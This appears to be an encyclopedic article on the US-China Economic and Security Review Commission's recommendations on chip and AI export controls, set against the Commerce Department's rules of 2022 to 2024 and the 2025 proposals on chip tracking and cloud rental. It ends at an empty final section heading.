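# The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on Export Controls for Chips and AI

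## The commission and the Commerce Department's chip rules of 2022 to 2024

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the USCC, or the commission) is a bipartisan body that advises Congress on how trade with China affects American security. Advanced computer chips have become one of its main subjects. The commission argues that computing power decides the competition in artificial intelligence (AI), and that export controls keep China short of it. An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending an item abroad or to a named buyer. The commission cannot impose export controls; the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS issued three large packages of controls on chips for China between October 2022 and December 2024.

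### What the commission is

Congress created the commission on 30 October 2000, in that year's defence authorisation act. Its purpose under the law, which the commission's *Charter* reproduces, is to "monitor, investigate, and report to Congress" on the security implications of the economic relationship with China. The Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each pick three of its 12 members, so each party's leaders fill six seats no matter who controls either chamber. Members serve terms of about two years, can be reappointed, and must have some knowledge of national security and US-China relations. They choose a chair and vice chair from among themselves.

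The commission holds hearings every year and can put witnesses under oath. It can also ask the Defense Department, the CIA and other agencies for information. Its staff write issue briefs and research papers, and outside specialists write longer studies under contract. The commission's *Fact Sheet* lists staff backgrounds ranging from trade economics to weapons proliferation. Its *Research* page for autumn 2026 lists a contracted study of threats to undersea cables and a plain-English glossary of AI hardware and software.

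The commission's work feeds into an annual report, which the law requires by 1 December in public and classified versions. It usually appears in November. The *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) came out on 19 November, and the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), under chair Randall Schriver and vice chair Mike Kuiken, on 18 November. The statute requires each report to discuss the "adequacy of United States export control laws" towards China, so chip export controls fall within the commission's mandate. Each report must also recommend action by Congress or the President, though the statute does not require either to follow the recommendations.

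### How an export licence works

BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It keeps the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and know-how with possible military uses. Each entry gives a technical description and the reasons for control. Those reasons determine which destinations need a licence. An exporter matches its product to an entry and looks up the destination country. A product that passes both checks can still need a licence because of its buyer or intended use, if the exporter knows about them or has reason to know.

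The Entity List, kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), names foreign organisations that worry the US government and can receive controlled goods only with a licence. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove them, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the first of the three chip packages. China's National University of Defense Technology went on the list in February 2015. It had used American processors to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, that US officials believed served nuclear weapons work. The American design-software company Cadence still sold to the university between 2015 and 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Cadence pleaded guilty in July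 2025 and paid about $213 million.

An export that requires a licence may still be allowed, depending largely on the standard BIS uses to review the application. BIS weighs some applications case by case. Under a presumption of denial, it normally refuses but may grant the licence if the applicant makes a good enough case, which the Congressional Research Service notes BIS spelled out in 2023. Under a stricter policy of denial, BIS refuses applications as a rule, as it has for most exports to Russia since the invasion of Ukraine. The 2022 chip rule set a presumption of denial for China, except for chip factories there whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. BIS reviews applications to supply equipment to those factories case by case.

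The looser standards leave BIS considerable discretion to approve exports. Between November 2020 and April 2021, it reportedly approved licences for more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, although both were on the Entity List at the time. A licence's value is the most its holder may ship, so actual sales were probably lower. BIS used the same kind of discretion when it approved Nvidia's H20 chip for China in 2025.

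### Why the rules target chips, memory and machines

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions over its training data, and each use of the finished model, known as inference, takes more. Compute, the computing power available for both, limits how large a model a laboratory can train and how many people it can serve. Most of it comes from specialised processors, such as Nvidia's, that do thousands of these calculations in parallel. These processors would spend much of their time waiting for data without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside them. Thompson Hine, a law firm that advises exporters, calls HBM "critical to both AI training and inference at scale". Large training runs use thousands of processors, so the speed of the links between them also matters. A country that cannot buy the processors or the memory can try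 to make them, but it needs lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, and tools that etch material away or deposit it in very thin layers. A handful of companies, nearly all of them in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, make the best chipmaking equipment.

### The rule of 7 October 2022

BIS issued the first package as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects public comments. The equipment controls applied the same day and the chip controls two weeks later. BIS justified the controls by citing China's use of advanced computing to design weapons, including nuclear weapons, to make military decisions and to surveil its own citizens.

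Under the chip test, a chip needed a licence for China only if its processing score was at least 4,800 and its connections to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. The score was the number of operations the chip could perform in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on. This put different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. As BIS explained in a technical note, 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both come to 4,800. The calculation used the highest figures in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, except that for chips that run faster on "sparse" data by skipping the zeros, only the slower "dense" figure counted.

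Take Nvidia's A100, a standard AI chip of the time. Nvidia rates it at 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and

624 × 8 = 4,992.

The 16-bit figure, 312 trillion, gives the same score. The A100 therefore exceeded the score limit by 4 per cent, and its link speed of 600 gigabytes a second exactly met the other limit. BIS seems to have set both limits with the A100's specifications in mind.

Chips were only part of the package. BIS also put certain advanced deposition machines on the control list and then went a good deal further, requiring a licence for any item under its jurisdiction if the exporter knows that the item will help make chips at an advanced Chinese factory. A factory counted as advanced if it made any of these:

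- logic chips (processors) at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar, that is three-dimensional, transistors;
- NAND flash memory, the kind used for storage, with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM, ordinary working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less.

Exporters of chipmaking tools also needed a licence if they did not know what a Chinese factory produced. American citizens and companies needed one even to service foreign-made equipment at such factories. A separate provision covered goods for any Chinese supercomputer above 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion calculations a second) at double precision.

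Most of these controls would have achieved little if they had covered only goods made in America, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. BIS therefore relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The 2022 package added two versions of the rule, one for advanced chips bound for China and one for supercomputers, and widened a third to cover foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. BIS expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, some 1,600 of them because of the chip and computer controls.

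### The A800 and the rules of 17 October 2023

The weakness of the chip test was that a chip needed a licence only if it reached both the score limit and the link-speed limit. Nvidia's A800 had the same processor as the A100 and the same score of 4,992, but Nvidia cut its link from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence. The H800 was the China version of Nvidia's next and much faster chip, the H100. With a dense rating of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, it scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Nvidia still sold it to China without a licence because its link also ran at 400 gigabytes a second.

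A slower link between chips slows training when many chips work on one model, because they must constantly exchange results, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic inside each chip. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, which suggests that engineers could tolerate the slower link.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the test a year later. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Texts of New Chip Export Control Rules* (2023) reported that the agency released two rules on the same day, one on equipment and one on chips. The chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), removed link speed from the test. A score of 4,800 was now enough on its own to bring a chip under control, and the A800 and H800 were both covered.

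The new rule also covered chips scoring well below 4,800 by using a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without something like it, a manufacturer could have sold several small chips, each under the limit, for the buyer to wire together into the equivalent of one large one. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 came under the strictest category if its density was 5.92 or more. A second category covered less powerful chips in two bands. According to Export Compliance Daily, these were a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and a score of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2, with the density below 5.92 in both cases. BIS wanted to catch chips under the old limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

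Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, which is an H100 with many of its computing cores disabled. It is rated at 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368 (296 × 8), just under the 2,400 line. Because the score is above 1,600, the density limit of 3.2 also applies. The H20 meets it, with a density of 2.9 (2,368 divided by the area of the H100's silicon, about 814 square millimetres).

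| Nvidia chip | Score | Link, gigabytes a second | Density | Licence for China under the 2022 test? | Under the 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic capacity, so the 2023 rule did take a great deal away from Chinese buyers. But the rule no longer counted link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 a link of 900 gigabytes a second, faster than the A100's. The rule's test did not cover memory either. The H20 has more HBM than the standard H100 and reads from it faster, which suits inference, where the bottleneck is often moving data rather than arithmetic. A score based on operations per second is a much better measure of a chip's suitability for training than for running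 models.

BIS also widened the geographic reach of its rules in 2023. The original rule applied to shipments to China (BIS added Macau in January 2023), so Chinese buyers could still try to buy chips through a subsidiary or a middleman in a third country. In the new rule, BIS stated its concern about such diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country for which they were not licensed. It extended the chip licence requirement to three groups of countries, including the states under a US arms embargo and much of the Middle East and Central Asia. It also required licences worldwide for certain uses on behalf of companies headquartered in China. The companion rule on equipment covered more types of machine and applied to China, Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.

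### Memory and foreign-made machines: 2 December 2024

In late 2024, a Chinese company that wanted to make its own AI chips could still buy HBM separately and package it with a Chinese-made processor, because the earlier rules covered finished processors and the machines to make them but not memory stacks. It could also buy chipmaking equipment from non-American suppliers. The Congressional Research Service cites figures showing that direct American exports of such equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, excluding sales through third countries. But the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that Chinese "entities of concern" had kept buying machines from abroad, many of which depended on American technology or contained chips made with American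 tools.

The third package dealt with both. For memory, it created a new entry on the control list with a threshold of 2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that threshold, so the entry in effect controlled all HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *New BIS License Type C71* (2024), a notice to exporters, gave 31 December as the compliance date for most provisions. A licence exception exempted some shipments involving American or allied-owned companies. The control applies to memory as a separate product. Whether HBM already inside a processor package is controlled depends on the processor's own score, so the H20 stayed outside the rules until 2025.

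Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists 24 newly controlled types of machine and three types of software. BIS also added 140 names to the Entity List. It applied a tougher version of the foreign direct product rule to 16 organisations, nine of them new to the list and seven already on it. This version covers a wide range of foreign-made equipment if American technology went into the machine or into a component inside it. BIS also added a presumption that makes the rule easier to apply. American tools are so common in chip factories, it reasoned, that any chip has probably passed through one. A machine that contains even one chip therefore raises a "red flag" that the rule covers it, and modern chipmaking machines contain many.

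That is a very broad claim of jurisdiction, but BIS immediately narrowed it. The new rules generally exempt exports from a list of countries whose governments can control the equipment themselves. The list includes Japan and the Netherlands, home to Tokyo Electron and ASML. The package's effect on the most important foreign machines therefore depended on what the Japanese and Dutch governments chose to restrict.

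BIS also removed three companies from a programme that lets approved buyers receive American goods without individual licences. One was AMEC, a leading Chinese manufacturer of chipmaking equipment. It had stayed in the programme through more than two years of controls meant to stop China from building a chipmaking equipment industry.

The December package left some gaps open. The Congressional Research Service found that ChangXin Memory Technologies, the company leading China's effort to make its own HBM, stayed off the Entity List and could still buy American equipment. The company had reportedly recalculated the features of its memory chips to come in under the 2022 limits, and the December rule changed the definition of advanced DRAM. A January 2025 rule set out extra checks for BIS to require of foundries that make chips for others and firms that package them. All three packages governed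 where a chip could go, so a Chinese company needed no licence to rent time on the same chip in a data centre abroad, because it imported nothing.

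## What the commission recommended up to 2024, and what Commerce did

Before October 2022, the commission's main complaint about the Commerce Department was that it had not finished carrying out the 2018 export control law, ECRA. The law required BIS to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies missing from its control list. *Unfinished Business*, a staff paper by Emma Rafaelof dated 1 June 2021, reviewed the agency's progress. In November 2018 BIS had asked for comments on 45 sample technologies, including several kinds of AI, and received 246 responses, but it still had no final list of emerging technologies. The 24 items it had labelled as emerging all concerned chemical and biological weapons, pathogens or related equipment, and came out of talks with other governments. On foundational technologies, BIS had only asked the public how to define the term.

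The gap also affected foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that screens foreign purchases of American companies, relies on Commerce's lists to decide which deals investors must report. Rafaelof cited an estimate that American AI start-ups took in just over $17 billion of foreign money in 2019 and 2020. She thought clear definitions would probably have required some of those investors to notify CFIUS.

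Rafaelof also questioned BIS's growing use of the Entity List. She argued that naming a company works well against a known offender, but that controlling a technology deals better with a broad risk. The October 2022 rule took the second approach, controlling exports of chips and machines to all of China.

Commerce declined to respond directly to the paper, according to Reuters' *US agency not doing its job to halt tech to China's military*. Later in 2021, Jeremy Pelter, then acting head of BIS, offered the commission some explanation, saying that BIS did not want to get ahead of allied governments. According to Export Compliance Daily (2021), he also blamed the pandemic, because officials could no longer settle their differences in hallway conversations. In May 2022, BIS announced that it would stop trying to identify foundational technologies.

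Pelter had a point about the allies. The export control lawyer Kevin Wolf told the commission that, with rare exceptions, only the United States had broad legal authority to use export controls for more than traditional non-proliferation (Wolf, 2021). Other governments could block a sale that might help someone build a missile, but many had no legal basis for holding back a rival's chip industry. The commission's November 2021 report proposed a White House office to help coordinate export control enforcement, according to *U.S.-China Commission* (Fortnam, 2021). A version of that proposal returned in 2024.

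The 2022 annual report came out in November, several weeks after the first chip rule and too late to influence it. Its economic chapters included one on China's trade practices and one on American supply chains. The commission examined the chip controls in detail the following year.

### The April 2023 hearing

On 13 April 2023 the commission heard ten witnesses on China's military technology and on what export controls and investment screening could do about it. Carolyn Bartholomew, then the chair, opened the *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023) by crediting controls with some success. She noted that China's arms makers still struggled to build high-performance fighter engines and submarine propulsion systems. She was more worried about commercial technology with military uses, above all AI.

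Cordell Hull, who had run BIS as acting under secretary in 2019 and 2020, supported controls but doubted they would work for long. In his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2023), he called them "a time-limited solution" that may lose force daily as technology advances and buyers find ways round them. He thought the October 2022 rule was perhaps the most effective measure yet against China's own chip industry, but he wanted allies to join wherever possible and the United States to keep innovating faster than China.

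Hull criticized the Entity List. BIS lists each subsidiary by name and address, so a company can escape by changing either one. The Chinese firm Inspur was reportedly doing something similar within weeks of its listing. The regulations let BIS list a company that poses a future risk, but in Hull's experience the agency nearly always acted on past conduct.

Martijn Rasser, of the Dutch research firm Datenna, said the main obstacle to joint controls was that allied governments disagreed about what kind of threat China posed. The four existing international arrangements don't help much, because they work by consensus and Russia belongs to three of them. Emily Kilcrease, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the commission that CFIUS lacked the capacity to use its new powers fully.

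Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, argued in his written statement, *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), that military AI depends on training data as well as computing power. A machine-learning system needs training data that closely resemble the conditions in which it will operate. China has vast amounts of surveillance footage for training facial recognition, but that footage is little use for guiding a missile. Allen thought China might have no data advantage over the United States in missile targeting or drone navigation. The commission took up this argument in its 2023 report, which listed data and a shortage of engineers, alongside access to chips, as limits on Chinese military AI.

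### How a buyer could get round the equipment rule

The report was published on 14 November 2023. Its most newsworthy finding was in *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023), the chapter that grew out of the April hearing. The 2022 rule required a licence for most equipment only if the exporter knew the equipment would go to an advanced factory. But the same machine can often be used on an old production line or a new one. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, argued that most of the deposition, etching, cleaning and measuring tools needed for 7-nanometre chips could plausibly be used for 28-nanometre chips, an older generation that the rule did not restrict.

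A Chinese chipmaker could therefore order a machine, say it was for a 28-nanometre line, and often get it. BIS could verify the claim only by inspecting the factory, and it had few people to send. It issued 41,446 licences in the 2021 financial year, and only 1,030 of them, about 2.5 per cent, received an end-use check.

SMIC's listing had a similar weakness. When BIS put the company on the Entity List in December 2020, it applied the presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for making advanced chips, which excluded tools that also work on older production lines. SMIC accounted for as much as $42 billion of the more than $100 billion in licences that BIS had approved by April 2021.

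The commission relied mainly on outside analysts for its finding. Besides Patel, it cited Douglas Fuller of Copenhagen Business School, who had at first believed that SMIC's 7-nanometre process produced very few working chips. He changed his mind in September 2023, after industry insiders told him that Chinese factories were still getting equipment through gaps in the controls. That month Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

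The phone showed that SMIC could make such chips, but not where it got the machines. The Taipei Times (2023) noted in its account of the report that SMIC might have bought some of them before October 2022. SMIC also used Dutch lithography machines that China could still legally buy until the end of 2023. The rule did have a gap, and the commission had good reason to think buyers were using it, but how many machines reached advanced production lines this way is unknown.

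### Stockpiling while the allies prepared their rules

Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to bring their equipment controls closer to the American ones, but Japan's new controls did not take effect until July and the Dutch ones until September. Chinese companies bought equipment in the meantime. According to the commission's *U.S.-China Bilateral and China's External Economic and Trade Relations* (2023), China imported $3.2 billion of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands between January and August 2023, 96 per cent more than in the same months of 2022. Its equipment imports from all countries came to $13.8 billion.

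These purchases were mostly lawful, and the machines were mainly suited to making older generations of chip. Here the commission worried that China would come to dominate the ordinary chips used in cars and household appliances. But if Patel was right about how interchangeable the machines are, some of the stockpile could also have been used to make advanced chips.

American sales went the other way over the same eight months:

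- exports of processors and controllers to China fell by 67 per cent, from $4.5 billion to $1.5 billion;
- exports of chipmaking machines fell by 36 per cent, from almost $3 billion to $1.9 billion.

The figures include products that BIS did not control, and the chip industry was in a slump in 2023, so the rules did not cause all of the fall. For machines, though, the contrast with the Dutch figures is clear. The United States restricted its own suppliers months before its allies restricted theirs, and China bought heavily from the allies in the meantime. Allen repeated this complaint to a House panel in April 2025, saying that officials had good legal powers but often gave China too much time to adjust, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025).

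### What the commission asked for in 2023

After describing the older-production-line gap, the commission asked Congress to order a study. It did not propose a way to close the gap, such as controlling more machines by type or barring sales to any factory site that also had an advanced line.

The commission wanted the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to assess within 180 days how well the chip controls were working, and to update its assessment every year. GAO was to examine whether China was still acquiring advanced chips or learning to make them, how far allied governments and companies were cooperating, and how China was getting round the rules. *Export Controls*, a later GAO report to Congress, covers the 2022 and 2023 rules but deals largely with how companies complied, what trouble they had, and what BIS did to help. This is useful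 to exporters but does little to measure the controls' effect on China.

The commission also asked Congress to hold hearings on a single export licensing system. BIS licenses commercial goods with possible military uses, while the State Department licenses weapons on its Munitions List. A single system might make it easier to police buyers in countries such as China, where it is hard to find out who owns a company. The commission left open which technologies to include and which department should run the system. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *New Tariffs, Export Control Reform Among Recommendations in China Report* that earlier administrations had pursued the idea and given it up.

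By the time this was published, BIS had narrowed part of the gap. Its equipment rule of 17 October 2023 added more types of machine to the control list, and a listed machine needs a licence for China even if the buyer wants it for an old production line. The commission's trade chapter covers events only up to 6 October, so it describes the 2022 rule. For machines that BIS left off the longer list, the need for a licence still depended on what the exporter knew about the factory.

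### The 2024 hearings and the chapter on technology

In February 2024 the commission held a hearing on emerging technologies, which informed the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* in that year's report. The chapter divides the AI competition into advanced chips, compute and cloud services, models, and data. The commission found that the United States and friendly countries were ahead in chips and that China was working aggressively to catch up. The United States also led in models and in total compute and cloud capacity, although several Chinese companies had notable cloud services. Each country had some advantages in data.

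In its 2024 key findings, the commission treated compute as one of several ingredients and did not rank them, which is a more modest position than claiming that compute decides the competition.

The commission identified a weakness in controls on physical chips. It warned that cloud computing created a heightened threat of "leakage", meaning that people in China could use advanced compute located elsewhere. The year before, it had reported that iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company on the Entity List, had trained its AI models on rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips. But none of the technology chapter's recommendations in 2024 dealt with the problem. In the best known of them, the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every mental task.

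The commission took up export controls again on 23 May 2024, at the *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024). Peter Harrell, a former White House official, drew lessons from the recent controls on China and Russia and called for a more comprehensive strategy on technology flows between the United States and China in his testimony, Harrell (2024). The export control lawyer Giovanna Cinelli used the chip rules as a case study in her written statement, Cinelli (2024). She described American export law as complex and at times inconsistent, both internally and between the agencies that run it.

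### The 2024 proposals

All 12 commissioners approved the 2024 report. Its executive summary, the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), lists a package on export controls among the ten most important of the report's 32 recommendations. The package mostly concerns who runs the controls and what resources they have.

BIS would get money for more in-house experts, enforcement agents and analysts, better access to commercial data, and closer work with the national laboratories. A fellowship scheme would bring in staff from other agencies. This proposal was the commission's most direct response yet to the gap involving older production lines, because a rule that depends on the buyer's intentions works only as well as the government can check them.

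Under the commission's proposal, the President would appoint a senior official to win support from other governments for American controls. He would also set up a joint task force under the national security adviser, with its own budget and members from Commerce, Defense, State, Treasury, Energy and the intelligence agencies. The task force would judge how well existing controls worked and advise on new ones that would do the least damage to American and allied economies. Commerce would still write the rules, but officials outside the department would check its results. In 2025 the commission went further and proposed merging BIS with other agencies.

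Finally, BIS would have to tell the relevant committees of Congress within 30 days whenever it licensed an export to a company on the Entity List, subject to limits on further disclosure. By April 2021, BIS had approved licences worth up to $61 billion for sales to Huawei, which shows why Congress might want to know. Officials would have had to approve each sale knowing that lawmakers would soon read about it, though the reports would not have stopped any sale.

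### How the recommendations compare with the rules

| Commission's work | Finding or request | What Commerce did | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff paper, 1 June 2021 | Finish the lists of emerging and foundational technologies | Dropped the search for foundational ones, May 2022; controlled chips and machines for all of China, 7 October 2022 | In approach only |
| Annual report, 14 November 2023 | Buyers claim that equipment is for older lines | Listed more machines, 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024 | Partial |
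| Annual report, 14 November 2023 | Yearly GAO review; hearings on a single licensing system | Nothing in the rules; both requests were to Congress | None |
| Annual report, 19 November 2024 | "Leakage" through cloud services | No licence requirement for renting chips abroad in the December rule | None |
| Annual report, 19 November 2024 | Task force, official for allies, more resources, licence reports | Controlled memory, 24 types of machine and more foreign-made equipment, 2 December 2024 | None |

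The commission and BIS were closest on equipment, where both saw that controls based on a machine's stated purpose were too easy to evade. They overlapped much less on chips. BIS's largest change in 2023 was to drop link speed from its test, and none of the commission's export control recommendations that year dealt with chip thresholds. High-bandwidth memory, a main part of the December 2024 rule, does not appear in the export control package the commission had published 13 days earlier. BIS was mostly deciding which goods to control, while the commission was mostly trying to change how the government manages controls.

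The dates are also evidence against influence. The 2022 and 2023 reports each came out several weeks after that year's rule. The 2024 report came out before that year's rules, but BIS could hardly have written a package of that size in 13 days. The commission may have had influence over a longer period, since officials may have read the 2021 paper or followed the hearings, and the December 2024 additions to the machine list came a year after the commission described the gap. No direct evidence supports this. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the text of that year's equipment rule, attributes the changes to public comments on the 2022 rule and continuing national security concerns.

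Others were also pressing Commerce, some with more leverage than the commission. On 28 July 2023 the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, urging her to tighten the 2022 controls because Chinese companies had found workarounds. The committee's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi* (2023) announced the letter, which came almost three months before the October rules and three and a half months before the commission's report.

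## The 2025 proposals: tracking chips, renting them out and refusing licences

The commission published its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2025, with all 12 members in favour. A year earlier it had asked for more staff at BIS and a new task force. It now also wanted location-tracking technology in the chips, a ban on selling the most powerful ones abroad, and less discretion for the officials who grant licences. Separately, it proposed merging BIS with other agencies, citing a gap between the controls "as written and their actual enforcement".

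### Why the commission turned to enforcement

Much of the case comes from the commission's work on China's partners. In *Axis of Autocracy* (2025), its chapter on Russia, Iran and North Korea, the commission cites reports that more than 70 per cent of Russia's semiconductor imports come from China, despite the controls imposed after the invasion of Ukraine. The commission argues that companies in China that help all three countries evade controls can share costs and learn from one another. A staff paper, *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025), adds that American sanctions and export controls were aimed at pariah states and rogue groups, and work less well against a huge trading economy with opaque customs and legal systems.

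This evidence mostly covers goods leaving China for its partners, whereas smuggled AI chips enter China. Some of the same methods probably work in both directions, but data on Russia's chip imports don't show how many Nvidia processors reach Chinese laboratories.

The recommendation on BIS appears in a different chapter, *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), which is about manufacturing. The commission argues that Chinese industries strengthen one another. Electric car makers, for example, drew on the country's battery industry, and several are now using their own parts and factories to build humanoid robots. China met many of the targets in Made in China 2025, its ten-year industrial plan, but missed those for advanced semiconductors and commercial aircraft. Chip smuggling matters more if advanced chips are one of the few important things China still struggles to make.

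That inference is reasonable, but the commission hardly develops it. The chapter contains little about chip controls before the recommendations, and none of the commission's six hearings that year had export controls or AI chips in its title. The annual report also finds that Chinese companies have made "notable progress" in advanced chips and AI despite the controls. Better enforcement would help if those companies are getting around the controls, but not if Chinese engineers are learning to manage without American products.

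### How smugglers move chips, and how many

Diversion often starts with a legal sale to a company in a country where the chips need no licence. Singapore and Malaysia, for instance, were outside the groups of countries that BIS added to its chip rule in 2023. The company orders servers, each containing several AI processors, and says they are for its own data centre. It then sells them, perhaps through another company or two, to someone who ships them to China under a false description. The manufacturer may know only the first buyer.

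Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and the published figures measure different things. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is very wide because the evidence is scattered and partial. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's controlled chips had entered China in three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. That figure is a minimum because it leaves out any deal the reporters did not find.

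In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), citing NBC. This is the largest figure from 2026, but it is an allegation about one scheme and not a national total. It is slightly more than Nvidia earned from licensed data-centre sales to China in its best reported quarter of 2026, though the comparison is rough because servers contain more than AI chips and the alleged scheme may have lasted longer than a quarter.

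### Tracking the chips

The commission wanted Congress to direct BIS to use its existing powers to require tracking technology in export-controlled advanced chips. Lawmakers had already proposed the idea in the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, six months before the commission's report.

That bill would require a way to verify where a chip is. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the draft allows for inspections of data centres, statements by the companies holding the chips, or location signals from the chips themselves. These methods differ greatly in strength. Company statements, for example, would presumably not stop a smuggler who is already willing to lie to a manufacturer.

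A location signal doesn't need GPS, which works badly inside a data centre. One method is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than

5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres

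from Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer over fibre. A slow network can make an honest buyer's chip look farther away than it is. A smuggler can't easily make a chip look closer, unless he extracts the secret key with which it signs its answers. He can disconnect it, but then its silence is a reason to inspect.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's word. His account is specific, however, and the timing method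 is not unusual.

In August 2025 Nvidia publicly objected that backdoors or kill switches in chips would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit and damage trust in American technology. It had a commercial reason to worry, as Chinese regulators had just summoned it over suspected backdoors in the H20. The argument is strong against a kill switch, which would let an outsider disable a customer's computers. It is weaker against a chip that only answers a timed message, although any new function in a chip's software needs protecting. Some foreign buyers may not care about the distinction.

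Some of the support is also commercial. In June 2026, three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders in a letter that reliable verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. All three develop location-tracking technology and acknowledged that they would benefit.

Tracking would not deal with every kind of evasion. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the chip will correctly report that it is in Malaysia.

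### Renting chips instead of selling them

In its most original proposal, the commission asked Congress to move the controls on advanced chips "from a 'sell' model to a 'rent' model". Chips above a performance threshold would be available only through the cloud, unless BIS had banned their export altogether. BIS would set the threshold and adjust it as technology advanced.

The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) proposes a licence exception that would let cloud companies rent powerful chips to customers in "countries of concern", including China, without applying for individual licences. The companies would have to check who their customers were, much as banks do. They would also have to report to BIS when someone from such a country tried to get access outside the approved procedure, or when an approved customer seemed to be using the chips for military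 work or espionage.

Renting has advantages for the country imposing the controls. A cloud company keeps the hardware, so its customer can't resell it or take it apart to copy it. The company knows how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and can cut off access the same day. Once Nvidia has sold a chip to a buyer in China, neither Nvidia nor BIS can do any of this.

A rented chip does the same calculations as one the customer owns. A Chinese company that rents several thousand processors for three months can train a model, download it and keep it after the contract ends. The commission already knew this from the iFlytek case, and in 2025 it proposed allowing rentals under supervision. That supervision depends on what a cloud company can see. The company can measure the size of a job fairly easily, but telling a military model from a commercial one may require examining the customer's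 data and code, which customers often encrypt.

The proposal also leaves basic questions open. Read literally, the rule against selling chips above the threshold would apply to buyers everywhere, including in allied countries, but the licence exception covers only countries of concern. The exception would also be useful only if a licence were required. When the commission wrote, Chinese companies generally didn't need one to rent chips abroad, so BIS would have had to restrict remote access before it could exempt supervised access. Commerce issued a rule on remote access only in November 2026.

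### Licences, intelligence and rewards

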